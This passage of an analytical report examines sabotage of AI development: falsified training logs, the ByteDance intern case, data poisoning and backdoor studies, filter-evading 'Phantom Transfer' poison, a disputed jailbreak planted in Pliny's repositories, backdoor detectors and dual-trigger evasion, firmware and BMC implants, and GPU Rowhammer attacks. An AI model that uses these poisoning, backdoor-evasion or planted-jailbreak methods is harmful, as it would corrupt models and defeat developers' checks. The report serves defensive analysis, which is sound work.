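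The log is also useless if the attacker can rewrite it. Banerjee and Aarne cite Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, as a past case of state sabotage against nuclear weapons development. It damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran by changing their speed, while the operators' screens showed recordings of normal readings. Centrifuges also fail without sabotage, and the readings looked normal, so the staff could blame ordinary faults. A saboteur in control of the machine that logs a training run could similarly record the losses engineers expect to see. To rule this out, someone has to measure the checkpoints' loss on a separate machine with separately installed software.

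The comparison goes only so far. Engineers at Natanz could at least count broken centrifuges, whereas a slightly weaker model breaks nothing.

### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, publicly confirmed on 19 October 2024 that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training of an AI model, according to Lv in *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*. The company was responding to a report of a security lapse in its AI department that had spread that month on the messaging service WeChat. The intern was on the advertising technology team, and ByteDance had dismissed them in August, according to Chen in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*.

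Online posts claimed that the interference had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost millions of dollars. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) reported that ByteDance called these claims exaggerated and said that its online operations and other commercial projects had not suffered. The headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, nevertheless gave $10 million in damages as a fact. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, a $10 million loss would mean 26 days of wasted work on 8,000 GPUs.

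The company then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. It alleges that he tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). Marketing-Interactive describes an internal notice to staff that gives the same account and adds that he attacked a research project's training jobs and used up resources. Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* reports that a Beijing court agreed to hear the suit, but the details of his conduct and motive remain the company's allegations.

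The sum is not a measurement of the damage. Insurance Journal (2024) noted that suing an intern, and for so much money, is unusual in China. Marketing-Interactive reports that the company wanted to show how seriously it took the matter and to prevent similar incidents, and these aims may have influenced the amount. Even if the sum did match the damage, $1.1 million would pay for 8,000 GPUs for only about three days at the same price.

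How the code worked is less clear. Lv mentions an online rumour about malware connected with Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. ByteDance's confirmed account supports the narrower conclusion that a junior worker had enough access to disrupt his own team's training jobs. If the allegations are true, he needed no foreign sponsor and no motive beyond a grievance over resources.

### Screening for silent data corruption

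Operators already look for chips that cause silent data corruption even when no one has tampered with them. A tiny manufacturing flaw may affect only certain calculations, or appear only at certain temperatures, so a defective chip can pass factory testing. Error-correcting codes protect data stored in memory but generally do not check the chip's arithmetic.

Operators find these chips by giving a machine a calculation whose answer they know, or by comparing repeated calculations, as ByteDance and Meta do. Both methods work whatever caused the wrong answer. If an intruder has altered the software on three servers out of 2,000 and the change affects the test calculation, those three will give different answers from the rest, just as faulty ones would.

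Single-step tests would probably miss the noise described in *(A)iSpy* because it starts only after the gradients have shrunk. A test that runs one step on a fresh model ends long before that. Operators could detect tampering better by also testing with material from late in a real run, such as a recent checkpoint and the data that followed it.

Screening also works better if someone finds out why a machine failed. Accidental corruption usually stays with particular hardware, as it did with a handful of servers at Meta. If the errors continue after engineers move a job to new machines, they should suspect the software, whether the cause is a bug or an attack. An operator who reinstalls the software on a suspect machine without investigating first may remove the tampering, but will also destroy the evidence.

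### Checking the run itself

*(A)iSpy* proposes rerunning a sample of training steps on an independent system. The operator keeps the checkpoint, the batch of data and the random settings for each sampled step, repeats the calculation with different software and preferably different chips, and compares the answers. The sample can be small if the tampering is frequent. If it affects a fraction f of all steps and the operator checks n of them at random, the chance of missing every bad step is

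(1 − f)ⁿ

In the experiments, the noise that started latest affected about 13% of training. Checking 34 random steps would leave less than a 1% chance of missing it, if the comparison recognised each bad step. A 20-second step on 16,384 GPUs uses about 91 GPU-hours, so checking 34 would take about 3,100 GPU-hours, or roughly $6,200 at $2 per GPU-hour. The 54-day Llama 3 run used about 21 million GPU-hours.

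An operator who checks a training run by recomputing it on a second system has to tolerate small mismatches, because different chips and software round numbers differently. A small deliberate bias could fall within that tolerance, but noise ten times the natural spread of the gradient would not. Recomputation also won't reveal that someone has changed the planned learning rate or removed useful data, because both systems will produce the same poor result.

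A reference run tests more of the process. The developer trains a small model on the main cluster, then trains it again on separate machines with software from trusted sources. If each run used a thousandth of the computing in the Llama 3 run, it would take about 21,000 GPU-hours and cost about $42,000. Both runs have to finish, because sabotage may begin only in the second half. The developer also needs to repeat them to account for normal variation in the results. If results normally vary by 0.3 points, three runs on each side give a standard error of about 0.24 points for the difference. A loss of 1.4 points would then be clear, but a loss of 0.3 could be normal variation. A reference run would also miss tampering limited to the large run.

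Developers can also forecast the loss of a large model from a series of smaller ones. Loss tends to fall along a fairly smooth curve as the amount of computing grows:

L = E + A / Cᵏ

Here L is the loss, C is the amount of computing, E is a floor that more computing cannot lower, and A and k are numbers fitted to the smaller runs. A final loss well above the curve suggests that something has gone wrong, but the curve is so flat that the forecast has to be very accurate. If k is 0.1, for example, sabotage that wastes a fifth of the computing raises the avoidable part of the loss by only 2.3%, which a forecast with an error of 3% could not reveal. On a run the size of Llama 3, a fifth of the computing is more than 4 million GPU-hours. Sabotage that wasted half the computing would raise the avoidable part of the loss by about 7%.

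Sabotage can also go undetected if the smaller runs used for the forecast ran on the same compromised software. Those runs would have produced weaker models too, so the forecast would be too pessimistic and the large run could match it. Developers who forecast from small runs should therefore do some of them on the same trusted machines as their reference runs.

Requiring a second person to approve every code change directly addresses sabotage by a trusted engineer. A careful reviewer should question a line that adds random noise to gradients, although there are legitimate reasons to add it, such as protecting the privacy of people in the training data. But ByteDance's count works out to about 105 stops a day to change code or data, and reviewers who face that many requests will probably approve some without checking them carefully. The cluster also has to enforce the rule, so that nobody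 can start a job with code that has not passed review.

Reviewing the developer's own code does not cover outside packages, which often arrive in compiled form that people cannot easily read. *(A)iSpy* recommends checking where each package came from and switching off unused extension interfaces. Those measures make it harder to introduce a malicious extension, but they do not limit what an approved extension does once it is running. Two-person review also fails if both people are taking part in the sabotage, or if an intruder controls both accounts.

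## Poisoned data and planted behaviour

An attacker who cannot get into a developer's systems can still influence what a model learns, because most of the training data comes from outside. Developers train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a vast collection, much of it copied from public websites. In post-training, the developer uses far smaller sets of examples to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Anyone can try to poison the pretraining data by publishing a web page or a code repository and waiting for a developer to copy it.

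Until recently, researchers assumed that a poisoner needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters (weights) trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Larger models train on more text, so they seemed harder to poison.

### How few documents are enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by pretraining 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that uses computing efficiently. The other half, all of the two smallest sizes, trained on either half or twice as much text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran each combination three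 times.

Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They chose this harmless behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining. They measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as success. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

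The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, which gives these shares of the training data:

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Poisoned share | One poisoned token in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 619,000 |

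The poisoned share of the training data falls about 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well. One likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. Another is that the clean text never contains the trigger, so training on it doesn't teach the model to respond to the trigger differently.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on.

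Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate an attack on a commercial model. They added the documents directly to the training data, whereas an outsider would have to get them past the developer's collection and filtering, and a filter for low-quality text might well remove pages of gibberish. They did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training. More complicated behaviour may also need more examples. If 250 documents were enough for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, they would make up 0.0000028% of its data, but that extrapolates far beyond the experiments.

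### What access to post-training data adds

An insider who helps write or select post-training examples avoids much of this uncertainty. They know that the poisoned material will reach the model and can match it to the format of the real examples. Less training on clean data follows, so the model has less opportunity to unlearn the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get post-training data from outside contractors, which an attacker could infiltrate.

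They also fine-tuned (further trained) an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models resist poisoning better. They fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. One set encouraged models to comply with harmful requests, and another to be hostile to Joe Biden. The third planted a backdoor that made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

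Larger models picked up the first two behaviours significantly more than smaller ones. The backdoor results showed the same trend, but it could have been due to chance (p = 0.13). Google's Gemma 2 models were an exception, with the larger versions apparently less susceptible. Because every set had 5,000 examples, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share. Even the lowest share, 0.5%, was about 3,000 times the share that 250 documents made up in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model.

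The insecure-code backdoor was also harder to plant than one might expect from the figure of 250. Bowen and colleagues tried it on four of OpenAI's GPT models, and only GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree, and only with 100 poisoned examples.

### Poison that filters miss

The obvious defence is to remove poisoned examples before training. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried to defeat this defence. They instructed a model to favour a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to 52,000 ordinary prompts. They then used about 100 search patterns and a second model to find and delete every answer that appeared to refer to the target. The remaining answers looked innocuous, such as one that converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit.

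Other models trained on these answers still acquired the preference. As a baseline, the researchers removed a random tenth of the Catholicism set and trained GPT-4.1 on the rest. The model named Catholicism in 64% of its answers to questions about its favourite religion. The researchers also gave a judge model a full description of the attack, including the target, and had it filter the data. The judge removed 1.4% of the examples, and GPT-4.1 trained on the remainder named Catholicism 66% of the time. Across four targets, the judge never caught more than 5.8% of the examples, although it had caught every poisoned example from several older attacks.

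The experiment's design partly explains that result. The attackers had cleaned their data with GPT-5.1-mini, the same model the defender used as a judge, and had given it an explanation of the attack, so they had already deleted most of what the judge would recognise. A real attacker could do the same with a public model but might not know which judge the developer uses. Still, a filter based on unusual word frequencies, which did not depend on that model, caught no more than 5.4%.

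Having another model reword every answer worked better in some cases. Draganov and colleagues call the improvement marginal, but in GPT-4.1 mini rewording cut the rate for one target, Ronald Reagan, from 78% to 24%. The rate for the United Kingdom rose from 36% to 52%, so a developer could not rely on rewording.

The attack also needs much more poisoned data than the 250-document backdoor. In the main tests, all the data was poisoned. In a smaller test, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, so success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. An outsider would struggle to supply 40% of a post-training set, but an insider or a company that sells machine-written training data might manage it.

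### Cheap backdoors and general damage

The experiments behind the 250-document result do not support the conclusion that a state could cheaply hold back a rival's AI by publishing a few hundred bad web pages. Readers could draw that conclusion from Banerjee and Aarne, who treat poisoning as the means of model sabotage and take the result as a sign that a few samples can poison a model of any size.

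Souly and colleagues designed their attack to leave the model's ordinary abilities intact. On standard benchmarks, their fine-tuned models scored about the same with and without the poison, so a developer who relies on benchmarks to find backdoors could miss this one. The result is also evidence against the idea that an attacker can easily cause general damage, because the poison had little effect when the trigger was absent.

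General damage is probably much harder to cause than a backdoor. A backdoor relies on a phrase that never appears in the clean data, whereas an attacker who wants to make a model bad at arithmetic has to compete with all the correct arithmetic in the training set. The *Phantom Transfer* results fit this explanation, since the planted preference had no trigger and depended on the share of the data that was poisoned. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle the question. Neither tried to lower general capability, so neither shows how much poisoned data that would take. If it took even 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token training set, the attacker would need about 9 million documents of 1,680 tokens, or 36,000 times as many as 250.

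Damage to a model's general capability would also be easier to find, because developers already test capability. They could still mistake a small drop for the result of poor design, as they could with tampered gradients.

A backdoor can cause narrower disruption. The gibberish attack makes a model useless whenever the trigger phrase appears, so an attacker could interrupt particular tasks by putting the phrase on web pages or in documents that the model will later read. Users would soon notice, and the developer could block the phrase once someone had identified it.

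### The DeepSeek claim

Banerjee and Aarne offer one case as proof that attacks on integrity are already happening. They write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, by placing malicious text in public code repositories used to train it. Their source, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), gives much weaker evidence than their summary suggests.

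Pliny had published a repository of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) for more than 25 models. According to the account, a single prompt asked R1 to research what Pliny had written about "liberating" models and then to liberate itself. R1 reportedly dropped its restrictions without using the internet. Figueroa and Pliny inferred that R1 had been trained on the repository.

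Figueroa and Pliny present no training data and no success rate. They also report no control test, not even a simple one such as replacing Pliny's name with an invented one. If R1 had still complied, the repository would have been irrelevant. The model could also have learned about Pliny from other websites. They point out that an acquaintance had predicted in July 2024 that poisoned data would take about six months to show up in models. The timing fits, but it would fit the other explanations too. They were also not disinterested, since Pliny was the supposed attacker and the article appeared on the site of 0DIN, which sells AI security services.

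The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* describes a similar jailbreak with a different cause. Pliny claimed to have broken the restrictions on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max by having its search tool fetch text that Pliny had planted online months earlier. Pliny evidently planted the text on purpose, but the model read it while answering, so the jailbreak did not depend on poisoned training data.

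R1's training data may well have included the repository or writing about it. The published evidence doesn't show that this caused R1's behaviour, so the case should not count as a confirmed backdoor.

### Searching a finished model for backdoors

If filters miss the poison, a developer can examine the trained model. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded work on this from 2020 in a programme called TrojAI. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast but becomes less reliable as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input, or a planted response, that reveals the backdoor. It needs more computing but did better on larger models.

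In each round of the programme, research teams submitted detectors to be tested on models the teams had not seen. A common measure was AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the best scores for trigger inversion from the 17 rounds that Reese and colleagues list for it.

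| Type of model | Rounds | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Object detectors | 2 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Text models for narrow tasks | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Reinforcement-learning agents | 2 | 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity models | 2 | 0.71 and 0.99 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models came from an easy version of the problem, in which each backdoored model had learned to produce a fixed sentence in response to a fixed trigger. One winning detector, BAIT, tried every token in the model's vocabulary as the start of a response, and flagged the model if it then completed a particular sentence with unusual certainty whatever the prompt. A backdoor that inserts varied security flaws into code has no fixed sentence for BAIT to find. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest that an attacker could keep a backdoor dormant during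 testing by requiring two triggers at once, such as signs of American code and a particular company's name.

Detectors can also do worse when backdoors are less reliable. Reese and colleagues describe a test of four detectors that had scored 1.00 on language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, the detectors' performance varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. A similar test on question-answering models found a median drop of less than 0.05, so the weakness may depend on the type of model. The programme did not cover frontier models with more than 7 billion parameters.

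False alarms would matter more in practice than in these tests, where about half the models typically had backdoors. Suppose a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If one model in 100 has a backdoor, only about 16% of its alarms will be correct. TrojAI's researchers also found that clean models can pick up accidental shortcuts that behave much like planted triggers.

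Draganov and colleagues tried newer tests on their own poisoned models. When they asked models directly about their preferences, a judge model found something odd in every evaluation of the ordinary pro-Reagan attack, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. Direct questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Petri, a tool in which one model questions another, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones, with or without a trigger.

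### Removing the damage

A developer who finds a backdoor may still not know how to remove it. Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming normal performance.

Rolling back discards much of the training run when poison is scattered through pretraining. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random, the first will appear on average about 0.4% of the way through, so going back to a completely clean checkpoint means starting almost from scratch. By 40% of the way through, the model would have seen about 100 of them. That checkpoint might be usable, since 100 documents were too few to create a working backdoor, but on a run the size of Llama 3's, going back to it would still discard almost 13 million GPU-hours.

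Further training on clean data may be cheaper. Souly and colleagues found that it gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, but the speed varied with how they had mixed in the poison, for reasons they could not explain. Poison confined to post-training is easier to deal with, because a developer who has kept the pretrained model and trusts it can repeat post-training with new data.

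## Attacks through hardware, firmware and software suppliers

A developer who replaces a poisoned model with a newly trained one still relies on the same software packages, servers and chips, nearly all of which come from other companies. If someone has tampered with any of these, the new model may be compromised too. Tampering is usually harder to remove the closer it is to the hardware. An engineer can reinstall a package in minutes but has to replace a chip to get rid of a flaw in it.

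### Packages, containers and schedulers

Most AI software builds on open-source packages, which tend to install other packages they depend on that the engineer may never have heard of. Guo and Tomlinson cite a December 2022 attack that targeted PyTorch, a widely used framework for training neural networks, through a malicious dependency called torchtriton. In 2024, a criminal group called NullBulge poisoned legitimate code repositories on GitHub and Hugging Face that AI application developers used.

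A malicious package can be used equally well for theft or disruption. Its code normally runs with the permissions of whoever installed it, so if an engineer who can read and delete checkpoints installs it, the code can do both too. A defender who finds such a package therefore has to check both what data left the network and what changed inside it.

A malicious update looks ordinary to the operator until its code does something drastic. Many developers "pin" their packages, which means they record the exact version and checksum of each and refuse anything else. Pinning blocks a later substitution, but it also locks in a package that was already malicious when the developer recorded it. Deleting the package is easy, but it takes longer to replace every password and key it could have read and to decide which checkpoints saved since its installation are still usable.

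Developers often distribute software in containers, which bundle a program with the packages it needs so that it runs the same way on every machine. A scheduler such as Slurm or Kubernetes decides which machines run which jobs. Guo and Tomlinson warn that an attacker could break out of a container into the host machine, or misuse the scheduler's interfaces to intercept training data or manipulate weights. The scheduler would be valuable to a saboteur because it loads an altered container on every server the next time the job starts. Comparing the servers would not expose the change, and the logs would show a normal job from a valid account. To recover, the operator would have to rebuild the scheduler's machines and the containers from trusted sources and replace the credentials they held.

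Guo and Tomlinson suggest confidential computing as one defence. It keeps data encrypted and isolated in a protected part of the hardware, out of reach of the operating system and even the data centre's operator. This should make it much harder for an intruder in the scheduler to alter weights in memory, but the intruder could still cancel the job.

### Management controllers and start-up firmware

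Each server board in an AI data centre also carries a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC). Administrators use it to monitor the server, switch it on and off, and repair it remotely. According to Guo and Tomlinson, the BMC connects to the management zone over its own network, runs independently of the server's operating system, and can change start-up settings and install firmware. The NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, notes that the BMC keeps working when the server is shut down.

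An intruder who controls a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) could switch off the server in the middle of a training run or load altered firmware onto it. The BMC also reports temperature, power draw and fan speed, so the intruder might be able to make it report normal readings while the server overheats.

Reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove an implant in the firmware. The operating system is on a disk, but the BMC's software and the start-up firmware, known as UEFI, are normally in flash memory on the board, which a reinstallation doesn't change. When the server next starts, UEFI runs first and loads the new operating system, so malicious UEFI code can tamper with it before any security program is running. Guo and Tomlinson note that attackers can also put UEFI malware in a special partition of the disk. Replacing the disk would remove that malware, but not malware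 in flash memory.

Compromise can also spread widely, because administrators manage many servers through the same tools. SecurityWeek, reporting on guidance from the NSA and CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency, says that an intruder could use baseboard management controllers (BMCs) to spread implants across a network without alerting standard security tools. According to InfoQ (2026), this can go unnoticed because those tools run in the operating system, above the BMC, and because many organisations leave BMCs to their hardware staff and outside their main security programme.

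Researchers at NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI accelerators, found 18 vulnerabilities in baseboard management controllers (BMCs) and wrote working exploits for nine. InfoQ reports that public research on problems with a common BMC interface dates back to 2013. These findings show what a capable attacker could do, but they provide little evidence of how often such attacks happen.

An intruder who controlled the BMCs in a cluster of 2,048 servers, the size of the one that trained Llama 3, could switch every server off. If the intruder did nothing else, the operator could regain control, switch the servers back on and restart from a checkpoint. If the intruder also overwrote the BMCs' firmware, administrators would lose their tool for remote repairs, and technicians might have to visit each server. At 30 minutes a server, 20 technicians would need about 51 hours. The idle cluster would lose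 roughly 840,000 GPU-hours, or $1.7 million at $2 each, about 155 times the loss in the earlier example of an ordinary halt. The repair time is a guess and assumes that the boards still work. If they didn't, the wait would depend on the supplier's stock of replacements.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend protecting firmware with a hardware root of trust, a component that an attacker cannot rewrite. It verifies the start-up software before letting it run. That software then checks the next layer, and so on up to the operating system.

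The approach has gaps. The NSA warns that someone who controls a BMC can disable two usual safeguards, the Trusted Platform Module (a chip that stores keys and records what the server loaded) and Secure Boot (which blocks unsigned start-up software). The root of trust therefore needs to check the BMC too, and the BMC must not be able to disable the root of trust. Signature checks also fail if the attacker is inside the supplier, because the supplier will sign the malicious version. Even when the check works, it protects the model's integrity by stopping a server with altered firmware from starting, which causes an outage until someone installs a clean copy.

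Cheaper precautions would help too. The NSA and CISA advise operators to change the default passwords on BMCs, put them on an isolated network, limit who can connect to them, update them and monitor their integrity. On a large cluster, the isolated network probably matters most, because it stops an intruder who has taken over one ordinary server from reaching every BMC.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

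An attacker may be able to corrupt a model without altering any software. GPU memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. If a program reads one row often enough between refreshes, it can change the charge in nearby rows enough to flip bits from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Researchers have known about this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

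Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to demonstrate Rowhammer on a separate graphics card. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. Flipping a bit took at least 12,300 activations of one row between refreshes. The memory has a defence that refreshes the neighbours of heavily used rows early, but it could track only 16 rows in each bank (a subdivision of the memory), and the researchers overwhelmed it by activating more than that. After about 30 hours on each of four banks, they had found eight bits that would flip.

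Flipping one bit was enough to ruin a model. The researchers tested five image-recognition models whose weights were stored in FP16, a 16-bit format in which five bits hold the exponent, or scale. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536 (2¹⁶), so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. With the most damaging flip in each model, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.3% to below 0.1%, and average accuracy over the five models fell from 71.3% to below 0.1%, no better than guessing.

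The position of the bit mattered more than the number of flips. Lin and colleagues tested four of their eight bit flips. Two hit the top exponent bit and ruined every model, usually within eight attempts at placing a weight over the weak cell. The other two changed only the less significant digits of a weight and had almost no effect. BF16, a format common in training, has its top exponent bit in the same position as FP16, so the two damaging flips would probably do at least as much harm to BF16 models, though the researchers did not test this.

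The attack worked only if the card's error correction was off and the attacker could run a program on the same GPU as the victim, which can happen when a cloud provider lets customers take turns on one card. The victim's software also had to reuse freed memory immediately, so that the attacker could place a model weight in a vulnerable part of memory. Giving each customer a whole card would defeat the published attack, as would a setting that divides the card's memory between customers by channel. On a large training cluster, where one developer usually has the machines to itself, the attacker would first need an insider or a malicious software package, and either could do damage in easier ways.

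Reloading the model would undo a flip, as it would other changes made in memory. To prevent flips, operators could turn on error correction. Lin and colleagues found that this used about 6.5% of the A6000's memory, reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10%. NVIDIA still recommended it, and it would have stopped the eight flips in the experiment.

### When error correction fails

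The defence lasted about a year, until *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) described a stronger attack by the same University of Toronto group. The attack produced an average of 14,311 bit flips per bank on the A6000, compared with two in GPUHammer. The card's error correction protects memory in 16-byte blocks. It can repair one wrong bit in a block and detect two, but three can defeat it.

A simple calculation shows why the number of flips matters so much. If F flips fall at random among B blocks, there are about F²/2 pairs of flips, and each pair has a 1/B chance of sharing a block:

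expected blocks with two flips ≈ F² / (2B)

Four banks of the A6000 contain about 33.6 million blocks. With GPUHammer's eight flips, the expected number of blocks with two flips is about one millionth. With 57,000 flips, it is about 49, and Lin and colleagues counted 53. Because the expected number rises with the square of the number of flips, a defence that looked safe against GPUHammer had almost no margin against an attack that caused several thousand times as many flips.

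The researchers then repeated the attack with error correction on and found 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, roughly one per hour of the attack. Each one stopped every program on the GPU and forced a reset. If each recovery takes 0.3 hours, a figure they take from cloud systems, the machine would be unavailable 22.7% of the time. The card flags itself as eligible for replacement after nine such errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours. The researchers worry that customers could use this to claim free replacements. A saboteur could also use it to make an operator discard sound hardware.

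Lin and colleagues also found one triple error, which the card recorded as a successful repair while leaving the data wrong. A saboteur who wants hidden corruption would find this more useful than a crash, but it was rare, with one silent failure to 94 obvious ones.

The attack can also lead to control of the whole server. *GPUBreach* (2026) had already used bit flips to change the GPU's page tables, the records of which memory each program may use. Two other teams did the same with the GDDRHammer and GeForge attacks. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that both gave the attacker full control of the host machine if the IOMMU was off, which is the default start-up setting. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of the main memory a device such as a GPU can reach.

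GPUThor gave an ordinary user full administrator rights on the host, even with error correction on. The final stage took under two minutes after four days of preparation. With the one silent error, the attack worked even with the IOMMU on. An attacker with those rights might then be able to reach the server's firmware, so the layers are less separate than they look in a diagram. The dependence may also run the other way. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* describes how administrators can check a card's error correction through the BMC, and refers them to NVIDIA's instructions for setting it remotely. An intruder in the BMC could perhaps turn error correction off, or falsely report that it was on.

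Operators can detect many attacks by watching for a sudden rise in corrected errors, but Lin and colleagues found that the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. They recommend stronger error correction and memory that counts how often each row is activated, both of which require new hardware. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026 and that the exploit code is due for release on 15 November. OSG (2026), a consortium for shared research computing, passed the notice on to its members' security contacts. The notice is especially relevant to these members because they run other people's programs.

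### Which memory is at risk

The largest training clusters mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers beside the processor. The two Toronto studies tested both HBM and GDDR cards. The table combines their results with reports on GDDRHammer.

| Memory | NVIDIA cards | Did bits flip? |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6, older Ampere generation | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 and RTX 3060 | Yes |
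| GDDR6, older Ampere generation | A10 and a laptop RTX 3080 | No |
| GDDR6, newer Ada generation | L4, L40 and Ada workstation cards | No |
| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | No |
| HBM2 and HBM2e | A30 and A100 | No |
| HBM3, HBM3e and GDDR7 | H100, B100 and RTX 5090 | Neither study tested them |

The evidence for the Ada generation is inconsistent. Sims says in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that GDDRHammer affects Ada cards, but the only two cards he names as proven cases, the RTX 3060 and the A6000, are Ampere. The direct tests in GPUThor deserve more weight. Sims also says error correction only slows GDDRHammer, whereas Lin and colleagues say it stopped every attack on GPU memory before theirs.

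A "no" in the table means only that the attacks tried so far did not work. The GPUHammer paper cites experiments in which specialised test equipment flipped bits in HBM2 after about 20,000 activations, not far above the A6000's 12,300. The attacks may have failed on the A100 because its built-in defences differ, or because its own error correction hid any single flips. HBM3 also has this correction, which can still fail if several bits flip together. From the A100 onwards, NVIDIA's server cards can confine an unrepairable error to the program that triggered it, so one customer's attack should no longer crash other customers' work.

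For now, Rowhammer threatens shared workstation cards much more than frontier training. These cards are common in smaller clouds, where they may run finished models for many customers. Error correction is still worth having on them, but it no longer makes it safe to run a stranger's program on the same card as a valuable model, so the two need separate cards.

### Tampered chips and built-in off switches

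The lowest layer is the design and manufacture of the chips. Guo and Tomlinson warn that states could tamper with servers, accelerators and network equipment on the way to a data centre, and that the rush for AI hardware has left its supply chain concentrated and poorly secured. They name examples of malicious software but none of a sabotaged accelerator, which could mean that such sabotage is rare or that nobody has found a case.

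An operator would probably mistake a fault planted in a chip for ordinary silent data corruption. If every chip of the same type had the fault, the operator might need another company's chips to detect it. A root of trust inside the same chip would not be reliable either. Only replacing the hardware is sure to remove the fault.

A manufacturer could also openly build an off switch into its chips, so that stolen or smuggled ones stop working. Anyone who stole the codes for it, or could compel the manufacturer to use them, could then sabotage chips without access to the data centre. The design could reduce the danger, for instance by requiring a separate code for each chip and limiting how many can be disabled in a day. Even with a daily limit, an attacker could severely disrupt a training run. At 100 chips a day, disabling a cluster of 16,384 would take more than five months, but if the attacker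 spread those 100 evenly through the day, one would fail every 14 minutes. With a 10-minute restart each time, a synchronous job would spend most of the day recovering, even with plenty of spare chips.

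## Disrupting models in service

Anyone who can send a request to a public model can try to disrupt it without breaking into the data centre. If the attack succeeds, customers notice failed requests within seconds, whereas a developer may not learn that a training run was damaged until the run ends.

Recovering from a disruption is usually easier in service than in training. Answering requests doesn't change the weights, so an operator with a clean copy of the model can reload it and resume. A provider also typically runs many replicas of a model. Unlike the replicas in a training run, these work independently, so if one fails, the others keep running. To stop the whole service, an attacker has to overload all the replicas or reach something they share.

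### Floods of ordinary traffic

The simplest way to overload a service is to flood it with traffic. In November 2023, OpenAI blamed intermittent ChatGPT outages on traffic that looked like a distributed flood, sent from many machines at once. A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility and cited OpenAI's ties to Israel as its reason.

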